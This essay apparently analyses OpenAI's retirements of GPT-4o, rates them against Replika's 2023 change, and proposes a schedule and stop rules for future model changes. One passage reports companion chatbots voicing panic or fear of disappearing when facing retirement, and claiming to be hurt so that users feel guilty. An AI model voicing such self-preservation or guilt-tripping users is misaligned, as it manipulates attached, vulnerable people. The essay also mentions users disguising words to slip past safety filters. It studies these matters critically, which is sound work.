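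The advice to provide a clear, final ending is therefore a poor fit for routine updates, since few users would want a formal goodbye every few months. A reliable schedule and a way to carry a companion from one model to the next would be more useful. Frequent changes also make testing harder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that short design cycles can leave designers unable to test how people behave late in a relationship. A company that replaces its default model every few months can't find out before release how someone will feel about the new one after ten months.

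Finally, OpenAI may not know who is attached. Replika's users could tell Luka by choosing "partner" or "spouse" in the app, but ChatGPT has no equivalent setting. OpenAI can measure emotional use in aggregate. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. But identifying individuals is harder and more intrusive. Some attached users also disguise their feelings. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's safeguards. If OpenAI tries to warn only attached users, it will miss many of them, so it has to warn everyone.

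### Rating the two removals of GPT-4o

Do and colleagues rated Replika's 2023 change on all four of their risk dimensions. They rated the withdrawal of GPT-4o during the GPT-5 launch high on relational discontinuity. They rated only four withdrawals high on population vulnerability, those of Moxie and three mental health chatbots, so GPT-4o's rating on that dimension was low. The ratings marked "author's judgement" below apply their definitions to the remaining cases.

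| Dimension | Replika, February 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High (study): users lost erotic role-play | High (study): users lost the model | High (author's judgement): users lost the model again |
| Population vulnerability | Low (study): the change affected users in general | Low (study): the change affected users in general | Low (author's judgement): the change affected subscribers in general |
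| Communication deficit | High (study): Luka gave no notice | High (author's judgement): OpenAI announced the removal on the day | Low (author's judgement): OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, a date and reasons |
| Transition-support deficit | High (study): Luka offered no practical help at the time | High (author's judgement): users could not keep the model at launch | Low (author's judgement): subscribers had had six months of legacy access |

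On launch day, the August removal of GPT-4o had the same risk profile as Replika's change. Wu describes the nearest thing to a farewell, a demonstration in which OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. OpenAI quickly restored the model for subscribers, but that doesn't improve the rating because the study's dimensions describe what a company has arranged by the time of the change.

The February ratings make OpenAI's handling look better than it was. The study accepted Soulmate's one week of notice as adequate, so OpenAI's 15 days must also count as adequate, even though Altman had promised "plenty". One kind of practical help is also enough to earn a low rating for transition support, and by February that help was running out. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to ChatGPT's GPT-4o, on 17 February, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The newest fixed version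 still available in the API dated from November 2024, so anyone who started rebuilding a companion there that spring was working with an older GPT-4o than the one they had lost.

The low vulnerability rating for February is the most likely to mislead a planner. Subscribers in general don't meet the study's definition of a vulnerable group, but OpenAI had enough information to treat those still using GPT-4o as a higher-risk group. They had kept choosing it for six months after its replacement, GPT-5, came out, and OpenAI had already listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

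The study's estimates suggest roughly how much the better arrangements in February should have helped. Missing transition support was associated with 49 percent higher odds of lonely language at the start of a disruption. If the missing support caused the whole difference, providing it would cut those odds by about a third (1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67), though the study's interval allows for a cut of 7 to 52 percent. Transition support would not reduce the extra suicidal language associated with relational discontinuity, which was high both times.

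### A plan for a future change of tone

Suppose OpenAI wants to replace ChatGPT's default model with a less effusive one and then retire the old model. A cautious schedule might look like the one below. Its timings are judgements, since no study has compared different timings.

| When | What OpenAI would do |
|---|---|
| Ten weeks before the switch | Rate the change on the four risk dimensions and begin a four-week test with attached volunteers |
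| Four weeks before | Announce the change to everyone inside ChatGPT, with a preview of the new model and the old one's retirement date |
| The switch | Release the new model in stages and keep the old one available, including to free users |
| 60 days after the switch is complete | Remind everyone still using the old model, and offer an export of their chats and instructions |
| 83 days after | Send a final reminder |
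| 90 days after | Retire the old model |
| 1, 4 and 12 weeks after both the switch and the retirement | Survey users, including people who have left |

The preview would let people find out whether they minded the change. OpenAI could write directly to anyone who had selected the old model by hand, chosen a conversational style or built a custom GPT. It could identify these people from their settings, without searching their conversations for signs of attachment. Free users can become as attached as subscribers. Keeping the old model for them would cost money, but a daily message limit could contain the expense.

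The test with volunteers should measure warmth and agreement separately. Two people told Eom and colleagues that they had to ask their companions for constructive criticism, because flattery was not always helpful. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants saw being "called out" by a companion as a milestone in the relationship. OpenAI may therefore be able to make a model disagree more without making it less pleasant to talk to.

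Testers should also ask the old model about its retirement. Some of the companions in Lee and colleagues' study expressed panic or said they were afraid of disappearing when users faced moving them elsewhere. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion, and notes that some chatbots make the guilt worse by claiming to be hurt. If the old model replies in similar ways, OpenAI should correct this before announcing a retirement date.

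Before the release begins, OpenAI should decide what results would make it stop, because it will have less reason then to explain away bad news. Suppose it gives the new model to a million randomly chosen weekly users and compares them with a million who keep the old one. At the rate OpenAI reported in October 2025, about 1,500 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in an ordinary week. Chance alone would rarely make the two groups differ by more than about 110 people, so OpenAI would probably notice if the new model raised the number by 10 percent, or 150 people. With only 10,000 users in each group, the same rise would be one or two people, too few to distinguish from chance.

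A sensible rule would be to pause the release if the new group's count were more than 110 higher. A harmless update would trigger a pause in about one of every 40 weekly checks, but that is a less serious mistake than missing a real rise. If OpenAI found a problem during the pause, it would fix the new model before moving anyone else to it, postpone the old model's retirement, and explain the delay. It would not stop the release because of the volume of angry posts, since that would reward whoever campaigned hardest.

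The count could be misleading. OpenAI has cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. People may also confide less in a colder model, so signs of crisis could become rarer in the data even if users were no better off. The surveys should therefore measure both groups' loneliness, sleep and contact with other people, as well as whether they like the new model.

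The surveys need to continue for months because distress may build slowly. Lee and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The forum's mood had been improving slowly. It changed little when GPT-5 arrived, but afterwards it began to decline. The decline was tiny, about 0.03 over 100 days on a scale from 0 to 1, so a two-week study could easily have missed it. GPT-5 may not have been the only cause, since ChatGPT's safety router arrived in the same period.

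### When a safety fix can't wait

This schedule would be far too slow for a model that was encouraging delusions or helping someone plan a suicide. OpenAI should stop behaviour like that the same day and offer no legacy access to the model.

OpenAI still owes users an explanation, and should give it inside the conversation. It announced its safety router on 2 September 2025, but on 27 September the head of ChatGPT was still explaining the switches on X while users argued about them. A message in the chat could have told users about each switch as it happened.

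When a model behaves dangerously, OpenAI should change only what it must to remove the danger. If the model handles messages about self-harm badly, OpenAI can change those replies first and leave the model's jokes and pet names alone. Within two weeks, OpenAI should publish what the fix changed and restore anything harmless that was removed by accident. If a narrow fix doesn't work, OpenAI may have to withdraw the whole model with a few days' notice or none. Users could still read and export their old chats, because that doesn't require the model to be running.

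A company could abuse this exception by calling every change urgent. A change should count as urgent only when waiting for the normal schedule would probably cause serious harm, and the company should have to publish its reasons. Saving money would never qualify. GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 wouldn't qualify on the reasons OpenAI gave, which were low use and better replacements. OpenAI also let business customers keep the model in custom GPTs until April, which it probably wouldn't have done in an emergency.

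### What people with ChatGPT companions say they need

The plan answers one of the main complaints of Lee and colleagues' participants, who criticised OpenAI for making changes without explaining them and felt that their concerns didn't matter to the company. Survey respondents rated the company's influence on their relationship about as high as the companion's. A published schedule wouldn't reduce that influence, but people would at least know when OpenAI was going to use it.

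Tone settings may help fewer users than OpenAI hopes. Some participants wrote detailed instructions for their companions, but others wanted to discover the companion's character and were reluctant to control it. The survey respondents leaned towards letting a personality emerge. Someone who thinks of a companion as having a mind of its own may find a warmth setting distasteful, like being asked to adjust a friend. OpenAI should therefore carry over people's existing instructions and memories automatically, and offer the settings as an extra.

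Many participants had moved their companions to Claude, Grok, Gemini or other services by copying memory logs and instructions. One said her companion on Grok still said the same things, "maybe a little less poetic". For people like her, a good export tool may matter more than another month with the old model, so the plan should offer one from the day of the announcement instead of waiting until the 60-day reminder.

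They also wanted fewer abrupt, cold redirections to safety messages, and many looked for ways around them. Lee and colleagues question whether restricting companionship is the best approach, given how determined people were to continue. They can't tell from their evidence, because they recruited participants from companion communities. Someone who took a safety message as a cue to spend less time with ChatGPT would probably have left those communities before seeing the invitation.

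Many campaigners want OpenAI to keep GPT-4o permanently, which the plan doesn't offer. Wu found that 27,560 of the #Keep4o posts made an explicit demand. Of these, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o, and only 12 percent asked for a fairer transition. A 90-day schedule mainly meets the last and least common demand. But 58 percent of these posts didn't ask for access, so OpenAI could meet some of the campaign's demands without running GPT-4o for ever. Like Wu's other figures, these are approximate.

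Managing a personality change better would not be enough for some people. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees named emotional dependence on ChatGPT as the biggest concern, adding "I am not blind", and in the same answer called GPT-5 horrible for its lack of warmth. Ninety days would give that person time to look for companionship elsewhere, but OpenAI would also have to suggest in its notices where to look.
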